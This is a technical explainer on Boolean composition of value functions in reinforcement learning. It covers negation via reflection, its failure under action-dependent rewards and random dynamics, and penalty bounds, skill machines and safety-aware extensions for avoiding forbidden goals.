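The optimal extended values of the negated task are therefore the reflection of the original ones. The second line works because the sum of step rewards along the route appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving one copy. Negating the values directly would make this negative sum positive, the same problem that arose from flipping the sign of every step reward. For goals the agent cannot reach, all three values contain the same penalty, so one copy of it also remains.

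The values for "not A" at the start of the corridor world, with the best first move for each goal, are:

| Intended goal | Route cost | Universal | Empty | "Reach A" | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 |

The last column gives the exact return the agent would get in "not A" by going to each goal. The highest is 1.5, so the agent goes to B.

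The proof for "or" and "and" is similar. Both tasks give the same total reward along the route before the terminal state, so the larger of the two values is that total plus the larger terminal reward, and likewise for the smaller.

In his doctoral thesis, Nangue Tasse proves negation differently, by showing that the reflected values satisfy Bellman's equation for the negated task. Bellman's equation takes the maximum over the next action, and the maximum of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the maxima. The two are equal here because the same next action is best in the universal task, the empty task and the original task. This proof therefore also depends on the shared route.

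### Graded rewards, discounting and logical laws

Theorem 3 does not require the terminal rewards to take only two values. The graded task from earlier gives −0.1 at A, 2 at B and 0.95 at C. Its values at the start are −0.3, 1.5 and 0.05, and negation turns these into 1.8, −0.6 and 0.05. These are the correct values for the negated task, which gives 2 at A, −0.1 at B and 0.95 at C. The agent therefore solves the negated task exactly, even though the task and its negation do not obey the complement laws.

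The doctoral thesis also covers discounted tasks in which moves have no reward, such as the packing problem with a discount factor of 0.95. The value of a goal *T* moves away is then its terminal reward times $0.95^T$, a factor that is the same in every task. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a goal 10 moves away with a reward of 0.3 has a value of about 0.18. The universal value is 0.60 and the empty value is 0, so reflection gives 0.60 + 0 − 0.18 = 0.42. This matches the discounted value of the negated reward, 0.60 × 0.7.

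Rewards need to be two-valued only for the laws of logic to hold. By Theorem 2, the optimal extended value functions then form a Boolean algebra, just as the tasks do. For example, suppose the values for the three goals are (1.8, −0.6, −1.0) under "reach A" and (−0.3, 1.5, 1.1) under "not reach A". The "and" of the two tasks takes the smaller value for each goal, which gives (−0.3, −0.6, −1.0), the values of the empty task.

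By Corollary 2, the map from each task to its extended value function is a homomorphism, meaning it preserves all three operations. An agent can therefore evaluate a long expression such as "(*M* or *N*) and not (*M* and *N*)" one operation at a time on its stored values. After each operation, it has the optimal extended values of an actual task, so errors do not build up as long as the learned values are exact.

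### From extended values back to a policy

To act, the agent needs one number for each action rather than one for each action and goal. The recovery step takes the highest value over the goals:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{g} \bar Q^*(s,g,a)$$

The agent then chooses the action with the highest result. For "not A", the reflected slices at the start state are:

| First move | Intending A | Intending B | Intending C | Highest |
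|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards A | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| towards B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| towards C | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last column is the ordinary Q-function of "not A", which no rule could compute from the ordinary values of "reach A" alone.

Lemma 1 states that the recovery step is exact, meaning that the maximum over the slices equals the ordinary optimal Q-value. An extended reward is never higher than the ordinary reward, because the penalty is at most $r_{\text{MIN}}$, so no slice can have a higher value than the ordinary optimal Q-value. At least one slice has exactly that value. With deterministic dynamics, the optimal policy of the ordinary task ends at one particular goal, and an agent intending to reach that goal gets the same return without a penalty.

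This is why the penalty formula has two terms. The recovery step only needs the penalty to be at most $r_{\text{MIN}}$. The term with the diameter makes the agent go to its intended goal, which Lemma 2 requires.

The published proof instead treats each slice as a separate task, so that the original task is the "or" of these tasks. It then uses Van Niekerk and colleagues' result that the maximum is exact for "or". Both arguments depend on deterministic dynamics, and the recovery step can fail when an action may lead to any of several goals.

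The agent has to reflect the values before taking the maximum over goals. If it took the maximum first, it would be reflecting ordinary values. The move towards A has an ordinary value of 1.8 in the universal task, −0.3 in the empty task and 1.8 in "reach A", so its reflected value is −0.3. For the moves towards B and C, the three values are 1.6, −0.5 and 1.6, so the reflected value is −0.5. The agent would therefore walk to A, the one goal it was supposed to avoid. This happens because the maximum keeps only the value for the best goal in each task, and A is the best goal in all three.

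### When the reward depends on the last action

The proof also assumes that the terminal reward at a goal does not depend on what the agent does there, an assumption that Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not state. The following check does not come from the literature.

The Boolean task algebra's definitions allow the reward at a goal to vary with the action. Suppose there are two buttons at goal A, one green and one red, and pressing either ends the run. Task *M* gives a reward of 2 for the green button and −0.1 for the red one. By the reflection rule for rewards, "not *M*" gives −0.1 for green and 2 for red. The universal task gives 2 for either button, and the empty task gives −0.1 for either.

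| | Green | Red | Value of arriving at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 2 | −0.1 | 2 |
| not *M* | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Universal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Arriving at A is worth 2 in both *M* and "not *M*", because the agent can press whichever button is rewarded. Reflecting the value from *M* gives 2 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.1 for "not *M*". At the start state, two moves away, the reflected value for A is −0.3, while the true value is 1.8. These tasks satisfy both of the published assumptions, so Theorem 3 is slightly too general as stated.

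The printed proof goes wrong where it uses the same last action for the original task and its negation. An agent picks the action with the highest reward in each task, and the best action in "not *M*" is the worst one in *M*. If σ is the sum of the universal and empty rewards, and is the same for every action *b* at the goal, the true value on arrival is

$$\max_b\,[\sigma - r_M(b)] = \sigma - \min_b r_M(b)$$

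whereas reflection gives $\sigma - \max_b r_M(b)$. Reflection is therefore too low by the difference between the highest and lowest rewards that *M* gives at that goal. "And" has a related problem. The contradiction "*M* and not *M*" pays −0.1 for either button, but the smaller of the two arrival values is 2. "Or" is unaffected, because the best action under the larger of two rewards is also the best action under one of them.

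The problem disappears if we treat "A with the green button" and "A with the red button" as two separate goals. It does not arise in the Four Rooms grid world either, because an agent there can end its run only by choosing to stay in place.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof define a desired goal as one that gives the high reward for every action. By this definition, A is not a desired goal in *M* or in "not *M*", although it is worth 2 in both. Their results therefore depend on the same condition.

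### Two learned value functions are enough

With two-valued rewards, Corollary 1 leaves only two possibilities for each slice. The route cost is fixed, and the terminal reward is either $r_U$ or $r_\varnothing$. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof state this as a lemma. If $\mathcal{G}^+_M$ is the set of desired goals in task *M*, then

$$\bar Q^*_M(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar Q^*_{\text{univ}}(s,g,a) & \text{if } g \in \mathcal{G}^+_M \\ \bar Q^*_{\text{empty}}(s,g,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

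"Reach A" consists of the universal slice for A and the empty slices for B and C. "Not A" consists of the empty slice for A and the universal slices for B and C. To negate a task, the agent can take the complement of the task's set of desired goals and look up the corresponding slices, without adding or subtracting values. "Or" and "and" work the same way.

An agent that has learned the universal and empty tasks can therefore solve every two-valued task. Any two tasks are enough if each goal is desired in exactly one of them, as with "reach A" and "not A", because together they contain both versions of every slice.

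In the original method, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give each goal a different binary label and train the agent on one base task for each digit. The desired goals in each task are those with a 1 in that position. They give the number of base tasks as ⌊log₂ *K*⌋ + 1 for *K* goals, though ⌈log₂ *K*⌉ digits are enough to tell *K* goals apart. The tasks "top" and "left" in Four Rooms come from such labels.

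Negation also requires the values of the two bounding tasks, which the base tasks cannot always supply. The bottom-right room is undesired in both "top" and "left", so neither provides its universal slice. The top-left room is desired in both, so neither provides its empty slice. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof therefore count the bounding tasks as well:

| Goals | Value functions with base tasks | With goal sets |
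|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 121 | 9 | 2 |

Once the agent has learned the bounding tasks, the base tasks provide no new information, because it already has both versions of every slice.

The goal-set method saves memory as well as training. An extended value function is a table with one entry for each combination of state, goal and action. The number of tables stored grows with the logarithm of the number of goals when using base tasks, but is always two when using goal sets. Combining tasks also takes less computation. The original method performs arithmetic on the whole table for each operation in an expression, while the goal-set method works out a list of goals and copies each slice once. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof say the original method needs up to ⌈log₂ *K*⌉ such operations. This is about right for a task with one desired goal, but a task with many can require a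 longer expression.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit this observation to Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022), whose *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* presents a method for an agent to decide whether it can solve a new task with its existing skills or should learn a new one. According to them, the 2022 paper included the observation that each slice takes one of two forms, but did not work out what this meant for combining tasks. Nangue Tasse went further in a doctoral thesis completed in 2024, which proved that the value functions correspond to sets of goals, and stated that the agent only has to learn the two bounding functions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's 2026 paper therefore mainly adds the analysis of costs, the experiments and a result about random dynamics.

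The goal-set method requires the agent to know which goals are desired, but an agent that has learned a task from its rewards may have only a value function. For this case, the thesis defines a second form of negation, which compares each learned value with two bounds, the values for the empty and universal tasks. If the learned value is closer to the empty task's value, the agent replaces it with the universal task's value. Otherwise, the agent replaces it with the empty task's value. With exact values and two-valued rewards, the result is the same as reflection.

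Graded rewards need a small change, since a slice may then lie between the universal and empty slices. If *t* is the terminal reward's position between the two bounds, from 0 to 1, Corollary 1 gives

$$\bar Q^*_M = t\,\bar Q^*_{\text{univ}} + (1-t)\,\bar Q^*_{\text{empty}}$$

A reward of 0.95 at C has *t* = 0.5, so its value at the start is 0.05, halfway between 1.1 and −1.0. Two learned functions are still enough, as long as the agent knows *t* for each goal.

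If the agent knows the actual terminal rewards, it needs only one learned function. *World Value Functions* shows that the agent can subtract the old terminal reward from a stored value and add the new one. In "reach A", the value for B is −0.6, which includes a terminal reward of −0.1. In "not A", the terminal reward at B is 2, so the value rises by 2.1 to 1.5. The same adjustment gives −0.3 for A and 1.1 for C.

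This method also gives the correct value in the two-button example, because it uses the highest reward available at the goal in the new task. The agent must also use the new rewards to choose its last action, since its stored values would still lead it to press the green button.

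## What an exactly negated task does and does not forbid

The proof shows that an agent can compute the optimal values of "not A" without training on that task, but it does not show that the agent will avoid A. Whether an agent that maximizes the reflected rewards avoids A depends on the size of those rewards and the layout of the world. Avoidance can fail in three ways even when every learned value is exact. The corridor examples below follow from the definitions and do not come from the literature.

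### "Not A" means "end at another goal"

Every run has to end at one of the shared goals, because the value of a policy that never terminates is unbounded below. Negation can change which goals the agent prefers, but it cannot make the agent avoid all of them.

The clearest case is the universal task and its negation, the empty task. Both produce the same behaviour from every starting state, because within each task all goals give the same reward and only the distance to them matters. In the corridor world, for example, an agent at the start walks to A in both tasks.

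In the packing domain of his doctoral thesis, Nangue Tasse labels the empty task "do nothing". The empty task gives no reward anywhere, so doing nothing is optimal, but so is packing every object. A designer could let the agent decline an instruction by adding a harmless stopping place to the goal set, so that "not A, B or C" would mean "stop there".

### When the forbidden goal gives the higher return

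Suppose we lengthen two of the corridors so that B is 25 moves from the start and C is 30. A is still 2 moves away.

| Goal | Moves from start | Return in "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.3 |
| B | 25 | −0.5 |
| C | 30 | −1.0 |

The optimal policy for "not A" now ends at A. The reflected values are still exact, and ending at A is optimal because the walk to B loses more reward than the agent gains by ending there. The wrong-goal penalty does not prevent this, because it applies only when the agent ends at a goal it did not intend to reach. Here the agent intends to reach A, so it receives the ordinary low reward, $r_\varnothing$.

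Write $c(s,g)$ for the total cost of the moves on the best route from state *s* to goal *g*. The agent prefers a desired goal *g* to an undesired goal *f* when $r_U - c(s,g) > r_\varnothing - c(s,f)$, or

$$r_U - r_\varnothing \;>\; c(s,g) - c(s,f)$$

For the agent to avoid an undesired goal, the gap between the two terminal rewards must exceed the total penalty for the extra moves needed to reach the desired goal. In the example, the gap is 2.1, but B is 23 moves farther away than A, which adds a penalty of 2.3. At 0.1 per move, the agent will make up to 20 extra moves to avoid an undesired goal, and at 21 it is indifferent.

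The condition has to hold from every state the agent might be in. On the last square before A, going to B takes 25 more moves than going to A, so the gap must exceed 2.5 for "not A". For "reach C" it must exceed 5.3, because an agent on the last square before B is 1 move from B and 54 from C. This is the highest threshold for any task in this world that has a desired goal, so with $r_U = 2$, a low reward of −4 is enough for all of them. Theorem 3 still holds, but the formula for the wrong-goal penalty now gives (−4 − 2) × 54 = −324 instead of −113.4.

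Another option is to restrict the recovery step to desired goals. The agent would take the maximum over B and C only and walk to B, for a return of −0.5. It would obey the instruction but no longer act optimally for the stated rewards. The agent must also know which goals are desired, as in the goal-set method of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof.

The problem also disappears in discounted tasks where moves and undesired goals give a reward of zero. A desired goal is then worth more than zero no matter how far away it is. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1, a goal 100 moves away is worth about 0.006, which may be hard to tell from zero if the learned values contain errors.

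### How large a penalty must be

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), also by the creators of the algebra, studies the same question for single tasks. An agent must reach a terminal state, and some terminal states are unsafe. A policy is called safe if it minimizes the probability of ending at an unsafe state from every starting point. The paper looks for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards are, and calls it the Minmax penalty.

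Their first example is a chain of four states. The agent starts next to the unsafe state and two moves from the safe goal, and each move gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent goes there, because the safe route has a return of −2. A penalty larger than 2 makes it take the safe route. This is the reward-gap condition again, with deterministic moves. When moves are random, the penalty must be larger, because the agent may need many attempts to reach the goal and could end the run sooner by entering the unsafe state.

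The general formula accounts for both effects:

$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}} = (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

*D* is the largest expected number of steps to finish among policies that are certain to finish. *C* measures controllability, which is how much the agent's choices determine whether it ends safely. It equals 1 in deterministic environments where a safe goal is reachable, and falls towards 0 as the agent's control decreases.

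In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues presented this formula as an exact threshold, claiming that any milder penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe. The original corridor world is a counterexample, because the formula gives −27.3 there but a reward of −0.1 at A is enough to send an agent solving "not A" to B. Nangue Tasse corrects this in his thesis, where the formula is only a bound. A penalty beyond it guarantees safe optimal policies, but a milder one may be enough. The thesis also gives a second, milder bound, equal to the total from receiving the lowest reward at every step of the longest safe route. A penalty milder than this fails for at least one task if the highest possible reward is large enough.

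The guarantee is conservative because it covers any rewards within the given range, including different rewards for moves. For the lengthened corridors, it requires a penalty of 113.4. The Boolean task algebra holds the step rewards fixed, so −4 was enough.

The thesis also claims that computing the Minmax penalty exactly is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. It argues that both bounds on the penalty depend on the longest path through the environment, which is hard to find, but this does not by itself show that the penalty is hard to find. In practice, the agent estimates the penalty as it learns, using the difference between the lowest and highest values it has seen so far.

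Nangue Tasse tested this estimate in a grid world with 11 positions, one of them lava, where a random move sometimes replaces the agent's chosen one. Without random moves, the bound is −9.9, but the agent learned a penalty of −1.1 and still avoided the lava. With more randomness, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer route away from the lava. In simulated robot tasks with hazards that end the run, the method had a lower failure rate than four standard algorithms, three of which are designed to limit safety violations. In a task with many hazards, it also earned lower returns.

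None of these experiments involved composed tasks, but the theory is relevant to negation because $r_\varnothing$ acts as the penalty for every goal that an expression rules out. A designer cannot simply make this penalty very large, because Nangue Tasse found that overly large penalties slow learning. The analysis covers only unsafe states that end the run, not dangerous ones that the agent can pass through.

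### Walking across a forbidden place

In the Four Rooms experiments of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, a goal position ends the run only if the agent chooses to stay there. Otherwise it is an ordinary floor square. An agent solving "not top-left" may therefore walk across the top-left goal on its way to another room.

For example, suppose A and B are in the same corridor, 2 and 5 moves from the start, and the agent can choose where to stop. In "not A", it walks over A and stops at B for a return of 1.5. Increasing the terminal penalty at A would not change this, since the agent never stops there.

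A penalty for crossing A would have to be part of the step reward, which Assumption 1 requires to be the same in every task. A designer can therefore penalize crossing lava in all tasks, but can't penalize crossing A only in the task "not A".

If entering A ended the run automatically, the agent could not cross A. But the same rule would apply in every task, including "reach B", where crossing A is harmless. In the shared corridor, the agent could then never reach B from its starting position.

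Whether crossing matters depends on the application. A robot that must not deliver a parcel to room A can usually drive through that room, but one told to keep out of a room where someone is sleeping must not cross it to reach the kitchen. The algebra can express only the first instruction. Researchers have extended it to cover routes, either by penalizing the places an agent passes through or by recording those places in the state.

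### Penalizing the route

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write that the original algebra "cannot handle problems of avoidance". In their version, goals are regions with labels such as A or B. A path produces a label whenever the agent enters a labelled region, and it satisfies an expression if the last label does. They then distinguish paths by what happens before the end:

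| Path | What the agent does on the way |
|---|---|
| Pure | Enters no labelled region except the one where it finishes |
| Minimum-violation | Enters as few other labelled regions as possible, if no pure path exists |
| Prioritized safety | Keeps out of the specified regions entirely and enters as few others as possible |

To produce these paths, Leahy and colleagues use a hierarchy of penalties in which each level is $C_p$ times the one below. The multiplier $C_p$ must be at least as large as the number of moves in the longest detour the agent might need. A single penalty at one level then outweighs a whole route of penalties at the level below. With a step reward of −0.1 and $C_p = 30$, the rewards are:

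| Event | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | $R$ | −0.1 |
| Passing through a region other than the intended goal | $C_p R$ | −3 |
| Passing through a specifically forbidden region | $C_p^2 R$ | −90 |
| Ending at the intended goal when the task does not desire it | $C_p^2 R$ | −90 |
| Ending at a goal other than the intended one | $C_p^3 R$ | −2,700 |

The penalty of 90 for ending at an undesired goal also solves the problem of distant goals, since no detour costs as much.

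Leahy and colleagues prove that, for minimum-violation paths under deterministic dynamics, the original rules for "not", "or" and "and" still give the same behaviour as training on the composed task. Reflection still works because the penalty for passing through a region depends on the goal the agent intends to reach, not on the task. The best route to each goal is therefore the same in every task, as the original proof requires.

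The weakness of this version is that it gives a forbidden region no more weight than any other. Suppose an agent solving "C and not A" can reach C either through A or through both B and D. The minimum-violation path goes through A, because it enters one region instead of two.

Prioritized safety corrects this by adding the larger penalty for passing through A in the task "not A". But the best route to C may now differ between "reach A" and "not A", so reflection no longer works, and Leahy and colleagues have to train each negated task separately. For a longer expression, they first use De Morgan's laws to move every "not" next to a single task, so that they only have to combine trained value functions.

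Even then, combining two negated tasks can trap the agent in a loop, which Leahy and colleagues call chattering. Suppose three equally long corridors lead to C. One passes through A, one through B, and one through both D and E. An agent told "C and not A and not B" should take the third. In "not A" on its own, the best route passes through B, and in "not B" it passes through A. Let *v* be the value of each of these routes from the start:

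| First move | "Not A" | "Not B" | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with A | *v* − 0.2 | *v* | *v* − 0.2 |
| Corridor with B | *v* | *v* − 0.2 | *v* − 0.2 |
| Corridor with D and E | *v* − 0.2 | *v* − 0.2 | *v* − 0.2 |

An entry of *v* − 0.2 means the agent would step into the corridor, turn back and take its preferred route. At the start, all three moves tie. After one step into any corridor, the smaller value is *v* − 0.1 for turning back and *v* − 0.3 for continuing, so the agent returns to the start and repeats this forever. Neither value function contains the third route, because it is not the best route in either task.

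Leahy and colleagues offer two solutions. Designers can train combinations such as "not A and not B" in advance and use only one negated policy at a time. Alternatively, the agent can learn extra routes for cases where it may pass through certain regions at a lower penalty. Learning these routes multiplies the size of the value function by the number of cases, which can reach 2 to the power of the number of goals. A proof in the supplement also requires a path free of forbidden regions. Without such a path, the agent may chatter even with these precautions.

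The experiments used a small grid world with exact values, a game with image observations and a simulated robot with continuous actions. In the grid world, reflection produced a minimum-violation path, while a separately trained "not A" produced a prioritized safety path. In the game, the agent using the original algebra went straight towards a suitable item and ignored other items in the way, while the agent using the new versions took account of them. The robot learned negated tasks separately even under minimum-violation rules, because reflecting values does not directly supply a continuous action.

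These results show that the method can work, but not how often. They are mainly example paths, and for the two environments with neural networks, the researchers chose the best policies from four training runs. The penalties also made learning harder, so in the game the researchers first trained the agent without them. Prioritized safety often worked without chattering, even when they ignored the conditions that their proofs require.

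### Recording the route in the state

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends the algebra to instructions in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to "not", "or" and "and". In one example, a robot must go to a button and then to a cylinder while never entering a blue region. A policy for "go to a button" fails if a blue region lies on its route, and negating "go to a blue region" only makes the robot finish somewhere else.

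The solution is to give the agent a memory by adding a marker to the state for each condition that may have to stay true or stay false. The marker switches on when the condition changes and stays on for the rest of the run. For example, if a robot starts outside the blue regions and then crosses one, its "blue" marker stays on after it leaves.

The agent also has an action that ends the run. The goal it reaches consists of everything that is true at that point together with all the markers that are on. "At a button, blue marker off" and "at a button, blue marker on" are therefore different goals, even if the robot is in the same place. "Reach a button without ever entering blue" becomes a condition on the final goal:

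$$\text{button} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{blue} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{blue marker}$$

The original "not" can express this because it only has to rule out certain final goals. The separate condition "not blue" excludes a button inside a blue region, which matters if the robot started in that region.

The agent learns one extended value function for each basic condition, such as being at a button. It gets a reward of 1 for ending the run when the condition holds, and 0 otherwise. All these tasks share the same states, dynamics and possible goals, including the markers, so the agent can combine their values with the algebra's usual rules.

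The method converts an instruction with several stages into a finite state machine, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. A planning step chooses a Boolean expression for each stage. In the example, the robot first follows "button, without blue" and, once it gets there, switches to "cylinder, without blue". The skill machine is the resulting machine, which matches each stage with a composed behaviour.

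The memory increases the number of states and goals. With three basic conditions and a marker for each, every original state has 2³ = 8 marker combinations, and there are up to 2⁶ = 64 goals. With only the blue marker, there are 2 combinations and up to 16 goals, so it helps to know in advance which conditions an instruction might prohibit. An agent cannot obey a prohibition zero-shot if it did not record the relevant condition during training.

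Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that skill machines are "satisficing", meaning that the agent completes the task and respects its constraints. The proof requires deterministic dynamics and assumptions about which goals the agent can reach. It does not guarantee efficiency, so the robot may go to the nearest button when another one is much closer to the cylinder. Further training can improve the route.

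They tested the method with exact tables, in a video game, and on a simulated robot with continuous control. They report optimal or near-optimal behaviour on a range of long tasks without further learning, and much better results than the methods they compared it with. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later re-ran the method with goal sets.

The two extensions treat a forbidden route differently. In Leahy and colleagues' extension, crossing A incurs a finite penalty, so an agent with no better option may still cross it. In a skill machine, crossing A irreversibly changes the final goal to an undesired one. If every route to B crosses A, "B without crossing A" is unreachable, and the guarantee no longer applies.

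### Boolean tasks and misspecified rewards

Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest in the 2020 paper that Boolean task expressions could help overcome reward misspecification, where a reward function fails to capture what its designer wants. They also expect these expressions to lead to safer agents "whose goals are readily interpretable by humans".

Writing tasks as expressions such as "blue and not square" avoids having to invent a reward function for each new task. It also avoids accidentally rewarding a beige square, which averaging the rewards for "blue" and "square" would do. With two-valued rewards, anyone can check an expression before the agent acts by listing the goals it marks as desirable, which is much easier than predicting behaviour from a table of numbers.

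But the expression specifies only which goals are desirable. The designer still has to choose the step reward and the two terminal rewards, and a poor choice can send the agent to a goal that the expression rules out. Given "not A", the agent goes to B in the short corridors but to A in the long ones, so the designer can't detect the problem from the expression alone. The designer can prevent this error by checking the reward gap once for the whole environment, which is still less work than designing a reward for every task.

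A negated task is hard to interpret because most people would take "not A" to mean "avoid A", while the algebra only ranks the places where a run can end. A list of desired goals does not show which route the agent will take, and an empty list does not show that the agent will go to the nearest goal anyway. Skill machines come closer to the ordinary meaning because they make the route part of the goal, but the designer has to anticipate which places might be off limits.

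## Counterexamples and bounds when an assumption is dropped

The exactness proof has two parts. First, reflecting each slice of a learned extended value function gives the matching slice for the negated task. Second, taking the maximum over the slices gives the ordinary optimal values. The two parts depend on different assumptions, so dropping an assumption can leave every reflected slice exact and still lead the agent to choose the wrong actions. Derivations and examples below without a cited source do not come from the literature.

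### Two-valued slices reflect exactly under any dynamics

The published proof splits each slice into the total step reward along a route and a terminal reward, which requires a fixed route. When terminal rewards take only two values, a shorter argument doesn't need a fixed route. The slice for a goal *g* is the value function of a separate problem with the same step rewards, the task's terminal reward at *g*, and the wrong-goal penalty at every other goal. The step rewards and the penalty are the same in every task, so the task affects the slice only through the reward at *g*.

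If that reward can only be $r_U$ or $r_\varnothing$, the small problem is identical to the one in the universal task or the one in the empty task. Identical problems have identical optimal values, however random the moves are. If *M* has the universal slice for *g*, "not *M*" has the empty slice, and reflection returns it:

$$\bar Q^*_{\text{univ}} + \bar Q^*_{\text{empty}} - \bar Q^*_{\text{univ}} = \bar Q^*_{\text{empty}}$$

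"Or" and "and" are exact for slices too. Raising the reward at *g* never lowers the value of its slice, so when two slices for *g* differ, their maximum is the universal slice and their minimum is the empty one.

Nangue Tasse likewise notes in his doctoral thesis that his proofs for composing extended value functions do not rely on deterministic dynamics. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof write that the reduction to two value functions need not hold in stochastic environments. More precisely, each slice still takes one of two forms, but the slices no longer contain enough information to find the best policy.

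### Why the recovery step fails when moves are random

Each slice treats ending at any goal but its own as a failure. This is harmless under deterministic dynamics, where the best policy ends at one particular goal. When transitions are random, the best action may lead to any of several desired goals, and no single slice counts all of them as successes.

Nangue Tasse gives a counterexample with three goals and three actions, each of which ends the run. Goals *g*₁ and *g*₂ give a reward of 1, *g*₃ gives 0, and moves carry no penalty. In the algebra, this task is "not *g*₃".

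| Action | Chance of *g*₁ | Chance of *g*₂ | Chance of *g*₃ | Highest slice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *a*₂ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *a*₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent chooses *a*₁ or *a*₂ and ends at the forbidden goal in a fifth of its runs, although *a*₃ would never take it there. A wrong goal has value 0 in the table, and a larger penalty would not change the agent's choice.

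The recovery step computes the maximum of several averages, while the true value requires the average of a maximum, which is at least as large. The recovered values are therefore never too high, and they also guarantee a minimum return. Write *F*(*s*, *a*) for the highest slice. Since extended rewards never exceed ordinary ones,

$$F(s,a) \;\le\; r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} F(s',a')\big]$$

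The right-hand side is the actual reward for taking action *a* plus the value of *F* for the agent's next choice. Applying the inequality at each later state replaces more of *F* with actual rewards, so the return of the composed policy is at least *F*. In the example, the agent expects 0.6 and gets 0.8. The bound also means that the agent cannot wander forever, because that would give an unbounded negative return.

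### A different best action for every set of goals

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show how much information the slices can lack. Their Proposition 2 states that some random environments have a different best action for each of the $2^{|\mathcal{G}|} - 1$ non-empty sets of desired goals.

The proof uses a single starting state with one action for each set of goals. An action leads to one of the goals in its set, all equally likely, and carries a penalty of 0.5/*k*², where *k* is the size of the set. Desired goals give a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A larger set has a smaller penalty but may include undesired goals. The best action is the one whose set matches the desired goals exactly.

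With three goals there are seven such actions. For "not *g*₃", the penalty formula gives −1.5, and the values are:

| Goals the action can reach | Cost | True return | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *g*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *g*₃ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *g*₁, *g*₂ | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.375 |
| *g*₁, *g*₃ | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| *g*₂, *g*₃ | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
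| *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ | 0.056 | 0.611 | −0.722 |

The composed policy commits to *g*₁ or *g*₂ and earns 0.5, while the optimum is 0.875. The policy would earn more by taking the action that can end at any of the three goals, including the forbidden one.

The paper prints the immediate reward as a positive number but subtracts it when computing returns. The proposition holds only if this reward is negative. If it were positive, the action for *g*₁ alone would have a return of 1.5 in "not *g*₃", more than the 1.125 for the action that reaches *g*₁ or *g*₂.

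Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method can always be optimal if it takes a maximum or weighted average over the Q-functions of a small set of policies. They mention exceptions, citing work on the linearly solvable problems that Todorov studied.

A compact method could still work for this example. An agent could store each action's cost and its chance of reaching each goal, then compute the exact return for all seven tasks by adding up the chances for the desired goals. This method fails over several moves, because the chance of reaching a goal then depends on the agent's later choices, which depend on the desired goals.

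### Permitted and forbidden accidents

In Proposition 2 the composed policy loses return but never ends at the forbidden goal. A small variation on the corridor world shows a more serious problem for prohibitions. The task is "not A", with rewards of 2 at B and C and −0.1 at A. The agent has two actions, each a single move costing 0.1. Both reach B 90% of the time. When the first action misses, the agent ends at C, which is allowed. When the second misses, it ends at A. With a wrong-goal penalty of −2.1, the values are:

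| | Misses to C | Misses to A |
|---|---|---|
| Slice for A | −2.20 | −2.00 |
| Slice for B | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Slice for C | −1.79 | −2.20 |
| Recovered value | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| True return | 1.90 | 1.69 |

The slice for B determines both recovered values and gives C and A the same penalty, so the agent is indifferent between the two actions, even though one ends at the forbidden goal a tenth of the time.

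Any small advantage in recovered value can make the agent choose the worse action. If the second action reached B 91% of the time and A 9% of the time, its recovered value would rise to 1.53 and the agent would choose it, even though its true return would be 1.71, below the first action's 1.90.

Lowering the reward at A does not help here, although in deterministic corridors it can keep the agent away from A. With a reward of −100 at A, the true return of the original second action falls to −8.3, but the slices for B still tie because ending at A or at C instead of B incurs the same wrong-goal penalty. The reward at A appears only in the slice for A, and the recovery step ignores that slice because it is lower.

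An agent that knows the transition probabilities could break the tie with one Bellman update. For each action, it would average the actual rewards for "not A" at the three goals, which gives 1.90 and 1.69. One update covers only the next move, so the agent would need more updates to account for later accidents. It would then be planning the negated task rather than solving it zero-shot.

### What the transfer bound guarantees

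*Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* includes a bound on the performance of a policy that an agent composes for a new task. The agent first works out which goals the task desires, then finds a Boolean expression for that set in terms of tasks it has learned. The doctoral thesis restates the bound with a proof that allows random dynamics:

$$\|Q^* - Q^{\pi}\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}_{T \neq T_F} + \mathbb{1}_{R \notin \{R_g\}}\big)\,R_\Delta + \varepsilon\Big]$$

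| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
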